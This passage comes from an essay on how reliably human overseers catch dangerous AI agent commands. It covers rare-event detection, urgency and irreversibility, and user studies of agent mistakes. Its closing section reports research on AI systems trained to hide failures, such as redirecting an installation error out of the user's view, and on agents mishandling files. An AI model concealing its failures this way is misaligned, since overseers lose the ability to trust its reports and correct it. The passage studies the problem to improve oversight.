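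Now suppose only one command in 100 is dangerous. An impression of 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely to come from a dangerous command as from a harmless one. But there are 99 times as many harmless commands, so the odds are still about 36 to 1 that this one is harmless. If both mistakes are equally bad, the programmer should approve it. The best threshold rises to 3.3, and the programmer then misses 90% of dangerous commands.

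Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the general formula. On the programmer's scale, where the average harmless command is at 0, it becomes

best threshold = sensitivity / 2 + ln(odds that a command is harmless × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) / sensitivity.

The table applies it to a programmer with a sensitivity of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Dangerous commands approved | Harmless commands refused |
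|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 7 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 99 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 56% | 1.6% |

The fourth row shows our usual deletion. Approving it loses the company 7 units, while refusing a harmless command loses it 1. A programmer who approves 63% of these deletions isn't being careless, because at this sensitivity they could catch more only by refusing so many harmless commands that the company would lose more than it saved. With a sensitivity of 4, they would approve only 9% at the best threshold.

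Severity can fully offset rarity, but only if the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm matches the ratio of harmless to dangerous commands. Making both errors 1,000 times more harmful doesn't help, because the ratio between them stays the same. The theory lets us calculate how far people should move their threshold, but it doesn't imply that they must miss rare dangers. We can measure how far they actually move it in experiments.

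### Tools, tumours and phone games

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Many laboratories have since found this *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one. Their threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in sensitivity was small enough to be due to chance. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies found the largest effects, which can happen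 when researchers publish only their striking results. Most experiments used a prevalence of 2 to 5%, and few went below 1%, where many overseers of AI probably work.

The best evidence about professionals comes from a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

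The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful, so it can't easily explain why they missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. But the error rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a higher threshold may not account for all the extra misses in the clinic.

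A category of danger can be fairly common even when particular kinds within it are extremely rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examines this using millions of rounds of Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so the gap probably reflects both low expectations and lack of practice. An overseer would have both problems with a kind of dangerous command they had never seen.

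### Misses that are slips of the hand

Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Someone who has pressed "nothing there" hundreds of times may press it again just as they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff tested this with a similar search task, in which they let half of the 20 young adults correct their previous answer.

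When 2% of the images contained a target, people missed 31% of the targets if they couldn't correct themselves and 10% if they could. With corrections allowed, how often targets appeared no longer had a reliable effect on the share people missed.

The usual answer to an approval prompt may be a single keystroke, so a short delay before the command runs would give the programmer a chance to catch a slip. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, while Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so it is hard to attribute the extra cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic to hasty keypresses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) also lists several attempts to slow people down or make them search more thoroughly, most of which did not remove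 the effect.

### Does severity make up for rarity?

Judging by their errors in the clinic, the radiologists behaved as if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests, or about 270 times as bad if they expected the usual prevalence of 0.3%. So they gave severity a great deal of weight. If they had been just as able to tell cancers from healthy cases but had considered both errors equally bad, using the best threshold would have meant missing almost every cancer.

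But in the laboratory, the same calculation gives a ratio of less than 2. Someone who applied a ratio of 80 there would have flagged more than 90% of the healthy cases. Perhaps the radiologists cared less about errors when there were no patients. Or perhaps they kept a fairly similar threshold in both settings, and it happened to suit the one where cancer is rare and missing it is terrible. Locke and Robinson report that people commonly move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough.

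*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people underreact more to severity than to rarity, so the two errors may not cancel out. In the study, 319 people judged which of two squares contained more dots. Sometimes a message said that one side was three times as likely to be correct. At other times, a message said that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. Someone trying to earn the most points should shift their threshold equally in both cases, but people shifted theirs less in response to the points.

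The dots had nothing to do with danger, and the rewards were small. Still, a similar imbalance would lead an overseer to approve many more dangerous commands. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A programmer with a sensitivity of 2 who adjusts fully for rarity but only half as much as they should for severity will approve 56% of dangerous commands, compared with 16% if they adjusted fully for both.

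Experiments that reward people more for finding rare targets have had mixed results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports an experiment in which people looked for several targets at once, earning points towards a £25 lottery. Giving more points for the rarer targets reduced misses, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which higher rewards restored detection of rare targets, and two others with contradictory findings.

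Severity should matter most when reviewers can hardly tell the cases apart, because their own impressions are then unreliable. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, created this situation with a simulated security patrol. Students memorised 70 "suspicious" people and later had to pick them out from a larger group, but the figures looked so alike that the students did barely better than chance. On some patrols, students were told that missing a suspicious person was dangerous, while stopping an innocent one was a minor inconvenience.

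The sensible policy on those patrols was to stop nearly everyone, but the students kept trusting their impressions and often let suspicious people go. Feedback reduced these errors only moderately, and financial incentives worked no better than the instructions. The errors remained common even in a version where students had never seen the suspicious people and so had nothing to remember. A programmer who doesn't understand a script may likewise approve it because it "looks fine", even when the stakes are high enough that they should refuse anything they can't judge.

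### Feedback, test cases and second opinions

Telling people whether they were right can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in threshold was larger when people got this feedback after every case. If targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The opposite happens in some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback. As examples of a category become rarer, people count more things as belonging to it.

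The feedback our programmer gets may be even more one-sided than in these experiments. When a harmless command runs without trouble, the programmer sees at once that approving it was fine, but they might not discover the damage from a bad one for weeks.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that false feedback can make people less likely to miss rare targets. In one version, the experimenters told people they had missed a target when there was none. A company could hardly do this to its staff for long without losing their trust.

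Inserting test cases is more honest, as long as people know about it. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling screeners immediately if they catch one. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L in a set of images, 10% of which contained a T. Mixing 50 extra images with a T into 250 ordinary ones made students better at finding the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms.

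However, when students had to look for both T's and O's, the test cases mainly helped them find whichever letter was more common in those cases. Eye tracking suggested that the students were looking first at shapes that resembled the test targets, rather than lowering their threshold or searching more of each image. A company that plants fake database deletions may therefore train its overseers to notice deletions without making them much more likely to catch a leaked password.

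Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies. Only one, a burst of common targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case.

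Low prevalence biases everyone in the same direction, so a second opinion helps less. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested this with people labelling images for AI systems. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but in one condition with 10% prevalence, individuals missed more than half the targets and pooling raised the miss rate. If seven independent reviewers each miss 30% of dangerous commands, a majority vote misses 13%, but if each misses 55%, the vote misses 61%. Letting any one reviewer veto a command would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

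### Risks that people read about

People often give a rare danger too much weight when they read a description of it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people treat a stated 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%. Suppose the programmer has to approve or refuse commands without reading them, each harmless command is worth 1 unit, and one in 100 does 50 units of harm. Approving is worth about 0.5 units on average, but a programmer who gives the harm a weight of 4% will refuse.

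This is a serious objection to the idea that people naturally overlook unlikely disasters, and it suggests that warnings could help. If our programmer reviewed commands as though 4% of them were deletions, rather than the actual 1%, they would approve 35% of the deletions instead of 63%.

But people who learn about a risk from experience tend to do the reverse. Experimenters study this with a "computerized money machine", as *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls it. A person sees two buttons and learns what each one pays by clicking on it. In an example from *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, the choice is between £1 for certain and a 10% chance of £10. Most people who read a description of these options choose the gamble, whereas most people who learn about them from experience choose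 the certain pound.

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues brought this *description–experience gap* to wide attention in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* illustrates the gap with vaccination. Parents who read about a rare side effect may worry about it too much, while a doctor who has vaccinated many children without incident may worry too little.

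Much of the gap comes from small samples. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a programmer has a 37% chance of seeing none in their first 100. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, they have a 61% chance of seeing none in their first 500. Dirk Wulff and colleagues analyzed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (2018). They found that people usually stopped sampling before they had seen every possible outcome, and that this was the largest cause of the gap.

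Small samples don't explain the whole gap, because some of it remained even when people's samples closely matched the true odds. *Experience and rationality under risk* adds that recent outcomes can have too much influence, and warns that a gap in choices doesn't prove that people weigh probabilities differently. Someone who has never seen a disaster may be correctly weighing the evidence they have.

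An overseer usually gets both kinds of information. The company's guidelines describe the danger once, and then the overseer approves thousands of harmless commands. Suppose a long run without incident leads the programmer to act as if only one command in 1,000 were a deletion, when the true figure is still one in 100. They would then approve 93% of the deletions. A warning attached to the dangerous command should work better than one in a training manual, if the company can tell which commands need it.

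Lack of experience can also make people worse at judging how much is at stake. In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), the economists Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin started from the idea that the brain has limited capacity and so represents common values more precisely than rare ones. They varied how often different payoffs appeared in a series of choices between a gamble and a certain sum. People's choices responded more closely to the payoffs they saw more often. In a separate task, people were faster and more accurate at saying which of two numbers was larger when they had seen those numbers more often.

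This suggests that a programmer who normally deals with harms between 0 and 1 has the lowest β for the harms that matter most, and may struggle to tell a 7 from a 10. They won't necessarily confuse a 7 with a 0, and Frydman and Jin studied sums of money, not disasters. But their results are evidence against using the same β for familiar decisions and for rare, grave ones.

### A reviewer who approves 99% of cases

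Rational inattention gives another reason why overseers miss rare dangers, because its formula starts from how often the overseer approves commands in general. If they approve 99%, then

chance of approving a dangerous command = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × exp(harm / λ)),

where λ is the price of a unit of information and harm is how much better it would be to refuse. The overseer has an even chance of vetoing the command only when exp(harm / λ) is 99, which means that the harm must be 4.6 times λ. Under the plain logit rule, they would have an even chance of vetoing a command that did no harm at all on balance.

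With λ = 1, this overseer approves 8% of the deletions that do 7 units of harm, about 90 times as many as the plain rule predicts. If they are tired and processing information takes them twice as much effort (λ = 2), they approve 75%, assuming their overall approval rate is still 99%.

The figure of 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 99, the same term that raised the best threshold in the signal detection example. In both cases, the evidence of danger has to overcome odds of 99 to 1. But in signal detection theory the reviewer's sensitivity is fixed, while a rationally inattentive overseer also looks less closely when they expect to find nothing.

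That is a reasonable way to save effort as long as the overseer's expectations are correct. If an update to the agent makes dangerous commands ten times as common, the overseer will keep checking as lightly as before until someone tells them about the change or they discover the damage.

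## Do people decide worse when a choice is urgent or cannot be undone?

An overseer who expects trouble may still have only a minute to stop it, and may be unable to repair the damage afterwards. Emergencies are often both urgent and irreversible. Time to think is more valuable when a choice cannot be undone, but urgency leaves less of it. The logit rule with a constant β has no term for urgency or irreversibility. It treats an irreversible loss as a large difference in value between the options, so it predicts that people will hardly ever get such a decision wrong, however little time they have.

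### What nuclear engineers assume about time

Since the 1970s, nuclear safety analysts have used *human reliability analysis* to estimate how likely operators are to fail at each task that an accident might require. Their best-known handbook, published in 1983, describes THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which includes the chance that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a given time. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists the values below. The last column shows the β that would give the same error rate for our usual deletion example.

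| Time available | Chance of failing to diagnose the event | Equivalent β for a gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | none |
| 20 minutes | 10% | 0.31 |
| 30 minutes | 1% | 0.66 |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 1 day | 0.01% | 1.3 |

By this standard, the β of 1 in most of our examples describes someone with an hour to decide. With 20 minutes, the same person would err about 100 times as often. The error rate in the first row is worse than guessing, so no β of zero or more fits it. In the first minute the crew is still working out what has happened, which the rule cannot represent.

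SPAR-H, a simpler method that grew out of THERP, starts with an error rate of 1% for a diagnosis and 0.1% for a simple action such as operating a switch. The analyst then multiplies this rate by a factor for each condition that makes the task harder or easier.

| Condition | Multiplier for a diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 10 |
| Extra time | 0.1 |
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
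| Highly complex situation | 5 |
| Little training | 10 |
| No written procedure | 50 |
| Missing or misleading instruments | 50 |

A crew with barely enough time and extreme stress has an error rate of 1% × 10 × 5, or 50%. If the situation is also highly complex, the product is 250%, which can't be a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the SPAR-H manual therefore multiplies the odds of an error instead of the probability, which gives 72%.

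That correction makes SPAR-H resemble the logit rule, since each condition adds a fixed amount to the log odds. But the calculation doesn't include how much harm an error would do. A graver emergency can affect the result only through the other conditions, mainly stress, and more stress makes errors more likely, whereas the logit rule predicts that errors become less likely as the harm they would do increases.

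### How much of this is data?

These estimates rest on little data. In a comparison of methods, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says THERP's numbers are based largely on its developers' judgment, with some support from the data available at the time. The figures for diagnosis time also rest on expert judgment. SPAR-H's developers drew on accident records but also compared their numbers with those of existing methods, so the agreement between SPAR-H and THERP is weak evidence for either.

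The numbers for stress are especially uncertain. THERP puts the error rate for a diagnosis under extreme stress at 25%, while SPAR-H's multiplier gives 5%. Boring and Blackman explain that researchers have few data on extreme stress because such experiments are difficult and raise ethical problems. The first version of SPAR-H, from 1995, did not lower the error rate when crews had more than 30 minutes, but later versions lower it by a factor of 10 or even 100. Boring and Blackman also warn that the effects of different conditions may not combine by multiplication.

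The NRC has developed newer methods, such as the one Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The NRC still relied on a panel of experts to estimate the error probabilities for a related method, designed for operating reactors.

Researchers have tested several of these methods against licensed crews in simulators. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports results from 14 crews in an international study and four in an American one. The table shows three tasks from the international study, each with a straightforward and a complicated version.

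| Task | Crews that failed, straightforward version | Crews that failed, complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate a leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Block off a partly open relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

In all three complicated versions, some instruments failed or gave misleading readings. The valve task gives the clearest comparison, because both groups had five minutes and the same stuck valve. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed an open valve succeeded, and all seven whose indicator wrongly showed a closed valve failed. A tight deadline did little harm when the information was good, but crews with bad information had too little time to discover the error.

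Most methods correctly predicted which tasks would be hardest, but they tended to underestimate how often crews would fail at them. For the steam generator leak, error rates estimated by different teams of analysts varied by a factor of about 30 to 100, even without the highest and lowest estimates. The observed failure rates are also rough because there were so few crews. The scenarios were unusually difficult and the deadlines were stricter than in ordinary safety studies, so real accidents would probably produce fewer failures. We can use these methods to identify the conditions that make errors likely, but we shouldn't trust them for a specific error rate, such as one failure by an overseer in 1,000 decisions.

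### Why slow decisions are often worse

The amateur chess players we looked at earlier blundered more when they spent longer on a move, and professionals show the same pattern. This is the opposite of what we might expect if time helps. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players of about grandmaster strength. Most players had at least two hours for a game, far longer than in the amateurs' online games. The researchers left out the first 15 moves, which players often know by heart, and used a chess program to find the best move in each position.

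Players chose the best move 56.5% of the time. For each extra minute they spent on a move, they were 2.3 percentage points less likely to find the best one. Much of this is because hard positions take longer. But when Sunde and colleagues compared positions of similar complexity, where the best move stood out by a similar amount and players had similar time left, each extra minute was still associated with a 1.6-point drop.

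They explain this with a model in which a person gathers evidence until one option is clearly ahead. If the evidence is strong, the person decides quickly and is usually right. Taking a long time to decide is a sign that the evidence stayed mixed, perhaps for reasons that no computer measure of difficulty captures.

Chess players were slightly less likely to find the best move when they had less time left, so it would be a mistake to conclude that hurrying helps. When two moves had taken equally long, the player with more time on the clock was more likely to have found the best one, by about 0.6 percentage points for every ten minutes. In the ten moves before move 40, when players are often short of time, they were about one percentage point less likely to find the best move than at other stages. The drop was about four percentage points when Sunde and colleagues compared moves that had taken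 equally long in similarly difficult positions. Players choose their own pace, so the data don't show what would happen if someone forced them to move faster.

A company could use this result to decide which commands to send to a second reviewer. If our programmer normally answers in ten seconds but takes four minutes over one command, they probably found it hard to judge, and their answer is more likely to be wrong. The company should be wary of judging overseers by their speed, since that would give them a reason to rush the commands that need the most thought.

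### The value of waiting

Irreversibility changes which answer is right. Suppose the agent proposes to delete an old archive. There is an 80% chance that nobody needs it, in which case deleting it is worth 5 units, and a 20% chance that a customer does, in which case deleting it does 10 units of harm. Deleting it now is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, so it is better than keeping the archive forever.

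But the programmer could spend a week finding out whether anyone needs the archive, and then delete it only if nobody does. The delay loses 1 unit, so this plan is worth 0.8 × 5 − 1, or 3 units. The second column of the table shows how the values change if the programmer can restore a deleted archive at a loss of 1 unit.

| Choice | Deletion is permanent | Deletion can be undone for 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
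| Delete now | 2 | 3.8 |
| Wait a week, then decide | 3 | 3 |
| Never delete | 0 | 0 |

The programmer should wait if deletion is permanent, even though deleting now has a positive expected value. If they can undo it, they should delete now and fix the occasional mistake.

With β = 1, the logit rule predicts that a programmer who considers only approving or refusing will delete the archive at once 88% of the time. If they also consider waiting, this falls to 26%. Raising β makes the first programmer even more likely to delete it, because it makes them better at choosing between those two options but doesn't make them consider waiting.

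*Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) tested whether people recognise the value of waiting. Participants were given an investment opportunity whose value fluctuated at random but tended to rise. At any moment they could pay a fixed cost and collect the current value, but they couldn't reverse the decision. The opportunity could also disappear without warning. The best strategy is to wait until the value exceeds the cost by a certain percentage, which depends on how quickly the value tends to rise, how much it fluctuates and how likely the opportunity is to disappear. For example, if the cost is $10 and the right percentage is 50%, a person should wait until the value reaches $15, even though investing at $11 would already make a profit.

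The 69 participants each played 80 rounds. On average, they invested close to the best moment when the right percentage was low, but too early in the three treatments where it was higher. They waited longer in the treatments where waiting longer was better, and by the last 20 rounds they were approaching the best strategy.

An earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, examines how participants learned. They reliably became more patient after losing out by investing too early. When they waited and missed an opportunity, they reacted less consistently but, on average, more strongly. In simulations, the two reactions eventually offset each other, leaving behavior near the best strategy.

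This is encouraging for decisions that people make many times, but an overseer may face a particular irreversible decision only once, so the early rounds are a better guide to how they will decide. Feedback could also mislead them. In the archive example, four out of five waits turn out to be unnecessary, and each one visibly wastes time. An overseer who reacts more strongly to wasted time than to rare losses could become less patient with experience, and the loss that would have taught them to wait might be irreversible.

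Oprea and colleagues found that inexperienced people tend to undervalue waiting. They didn't compare reversible choices with irreversible ones, so their experiment doesn't show that people think less clearly when they can't take a decision back. It is also limited evidence of impatience, because it is one experiment about money and people waited too long in some other experiments.

### When people do nothing

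People can also err by failing to act. *Omission bias* is a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to equal or smaller harm from acting. In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a hypothetical vaccine that could kill a child. Many were reluctant to use it even when the disease was much more likely to kill. Other researchers have questioned how common this is in decisions about vaccines. In a 2022 review of experiments on omission bias, Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman found a moderate effect overall, with a stronger effect when people assigned blame than when they made decisions.

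*Defaults*, the outcomes that follow if a person doesn't choose, also strongly influence decisions. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported in 2003 that 42% of people in an online experiment agreed to be organ donors when the default was not to donate, and 82% agreed when the default was to donate. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

People are more likely to put off a decision when the choice is difficult. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine a shop holding a one-day sale. When the shop had one attractive CD player at a low price, 34% said they would wait and learn more. When it had two, 46% said they would wait, although the second bargain could only have improved their options.

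People sometimes lean towards action rather than inaction. Football goalkeepers nearly always dive to one side for a penalty, although they would apparently save more by standing still, perhaps because a goalkeeper who doesn't move seems not to be trying. Which way people lean may depend on what others expect of them. An overseer whose colleagues expect work to keep moving could feel more responsible for stopping it needlessly than for letting a harmful command through.

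The effect on safety depends on what the system does when the overseer does nothing. Suppose our programmer lets one prompt in five expire and answers the rest correctly 95% of the time.

| If the programmer doesn't answer | Dangerous commands that run | Harmless commands that are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The system blocks the command | 4% | 24% |
| The system runs the command | 24% | 4% |

The same person lets through six times as many dangerous commands under the second system. Yet if half the commands are dangerous, the overall error rate is 14% under both. A researcher who fitted a single β to that rate would conclude that the two systems were equally safe, because a symmetric noise model doesn't distinguish between letting through a dangerous command and blocking a safe one.

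We could add a bonus for inaction to the logit rule. With β = 1 and a bonus of 2 units, the overseer lets our usual 7-unit deletion through about 1 time in 150 if silence means approval and 1 time in 8,100 if silence means refusal. Such a bonus might describe someone who weighs their dislike of intervening against the harm, but not someone who is in a meeting when the prompt appears, because how long they stay there doesn't depend on how much harm the command will do.

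A time limit makes approval by silence more dangerous. The chess players took longest over the positions they were least sure about. If overseers do the same, the commands that a system runs after 60 seconds without an answer will mostly be ones the overseer found hard to judge.

Blocking by default is safer for our programmer because a refusal delays the work by only a minute, but it isn't safer in every setting. In the simulated reactor, the crews didn't start the emergency cooling in time, so a system that waited for their permission would also have started it too late.

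### When to trust a quick judgment

Someone with no time to analyse a decision has to rely on intuition. Daniel Kahneman, who studied biases, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as fire commanders, had long disagreed about how far to trust it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice and quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

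Chess meets both conditions, which helps explain why strong players can play quickly and well. Our programmer's work meets them only partly. Database commands behave predictably, and the programmer finds out at once if one contains a typo. But disastrous commands are rare, and feedback on them is slow. An update to the agent may also change the kinds of mistakes it makes. The programmer could have excellent intuition about whether a command will work but very little about whether it will cause a catastrophe, and not notice the difference.

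Stanislav Petrov faced such a decision just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when he was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

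Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He had no experience of nuclear attacks, but his technical knowledge of the equipment gave him grounds to doubt it. Still, he recalled putting the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50.

We can't infer from this one case how often people get such decisions right. An officer who was wrong half the time would still have had an even chance of making the correct report that night. Petrov is also an unrepresentative example, because we remember him for making a remarkable decision. And we don't know what would have happened if he had reported an attack, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe the report.

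### Drills, checklists, time and more people

Preparation can probably make people reliable in emergencies. Nuclear crews practise in simulators because they can't learn from real accidents, and practice gives them the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. The straightforward steam generator leak resembled the crews' routine training, and 13 of 14 crews handled it in time.

Checklists can also help when time is short and a mistake may be fatal. In a 2013 experiment, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrests and severe bleeding. The teams missed 23% of the essential steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had a checklist.

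But drills and checklists prepare people best for emergencies somebody has foreseen. When the leak came with a second fault and missing radiation readings, half the crews failed. According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, some operators followed their written procedures so literally that they waited for conditions to worsen until they matched the wording. The researchers suspect this was a way of reducing mental effort under stress. A checklist for our programmer should therefore explain the purpose of each step, and drills should include commands with misleading labels as well as obviously destructive ones.

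A second person can notice what the first has missed, especially if the two look at different evidence. If both read the same false label, they may well make the same mistake. Working together also takes effort. In the simulators, operators who had split up the work sometimes failed to keep each other informed, or were too absorbed in a new task to react to an update.

More time seems to help even when the information is bad. All seven crews that missed the deadline for emergency cooling started it within the next 25 minutes, although two of their three level gauges were still wrong. An overseer of an AI agent can often get extra time more easily than a reactor crew, because the agent can wait. The company can also make many decisions less urgent and easier to undo in advance, for instance by having the agent move files to a holding area for 30 days before deleting them. Some actions, such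 as publishing a password, take effect immediately, so the overseer needs the extra time before approving them.

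## How well do people catch the mistakes of today's AI agents?

Extra time helps overseers only if they have a reason to use it. If our programmer thinks a command clears out temporary files, they won't ask a colleague or try it on a copy of the database, however long the agent waits. They respond to the harm they expect, which may be very different from the harm the command would do.

### Harm that the overseer can't see

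We can build this into the logit rule by using believed values instead of actual ones. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) does so for people who see only part of what an AI has done. The person forms a belief about what happened, averages the value of the possibilities, and chooses noisily between those averages.

Suppose the agent again labels its deletion "remove temporary records", but this time the programmer thinks there is a 5% chance that the label is wrong. If the label is right, approving is worth 1 unit. The table shows how often the programmer approves when β = 1.

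| Actual harm if the label is wrong | Harm the programmer imagines | Chance of approving |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 65% |
| 70 | 70 | 7% |
| 70 | 7 | 65% |
| 7,000 | 7 | 65% |

In the second row, the programmer knows how bad the mistake could be and becomes more careful, as the rule predicts. In the last two rows, the programmer takes no extra care because they don't know that more is at stake. The expected loss then grows in proportion to the harm, so the rule's limit on the damage from human error no longer holds.

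Lang and colleagues mainly study what an AI learns from such a person. In their example, an assistant tries to install graphics software and fails. It can either show the user the error message or redirect it to where the user won't see it. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

Suppose a failed installation does 5 units of harm, and a user who sees no error thinks success and a hidden failure are equally likely. The hidden failure then looks 2.5 units better than a visible one, and with β = 1 the user prefers it 92% of the time, although the two are equally bad. If a failure did 50 units of harm, the user would almost always prefer the hidden one. Higher stakes can therefore make people reward concealment more consistently.

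Lang and colleagues prove that training on such judgments can produce an AI that makes its work look better than it is, or one that wastes effort trying to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary logs. A person who knew exactly how the AI behaves could allow for the hidden errors, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. They also say that people don't follow the logit rule in practice and that assuming they do is optimistic, so they expect real problems to be at least as bad.

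An agent can leave its overseer uninformed without hiding anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often people approve a bad command.

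### Code that passes the checks

Measuring an error rate requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the mistakes are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote the code, and the participants could read it, edit it, test it or ask the agent about it. They had to run and pass a set of automatic checks before handing it in.

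There were two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that made the checks fail, and one with a *silent defect*, which the checks didn't detect. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee correct code.

One task was to add up what each gym member owed. The faulty program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

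Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as running the example again | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not in a way that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
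| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the first three rows, which include most of the failures, participants never had evidence that anything was wrong. Under the logit rule, they would weigh good code against bad and occasionally choose wrongly, but they saw no difference between the two. Making the defect more harmful would have helped them catch it only if it had led them to look in the right place.

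They also didn't know they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. Asking overseers whether they are sure would therefore be a poor way to decide which approvals need a second look.

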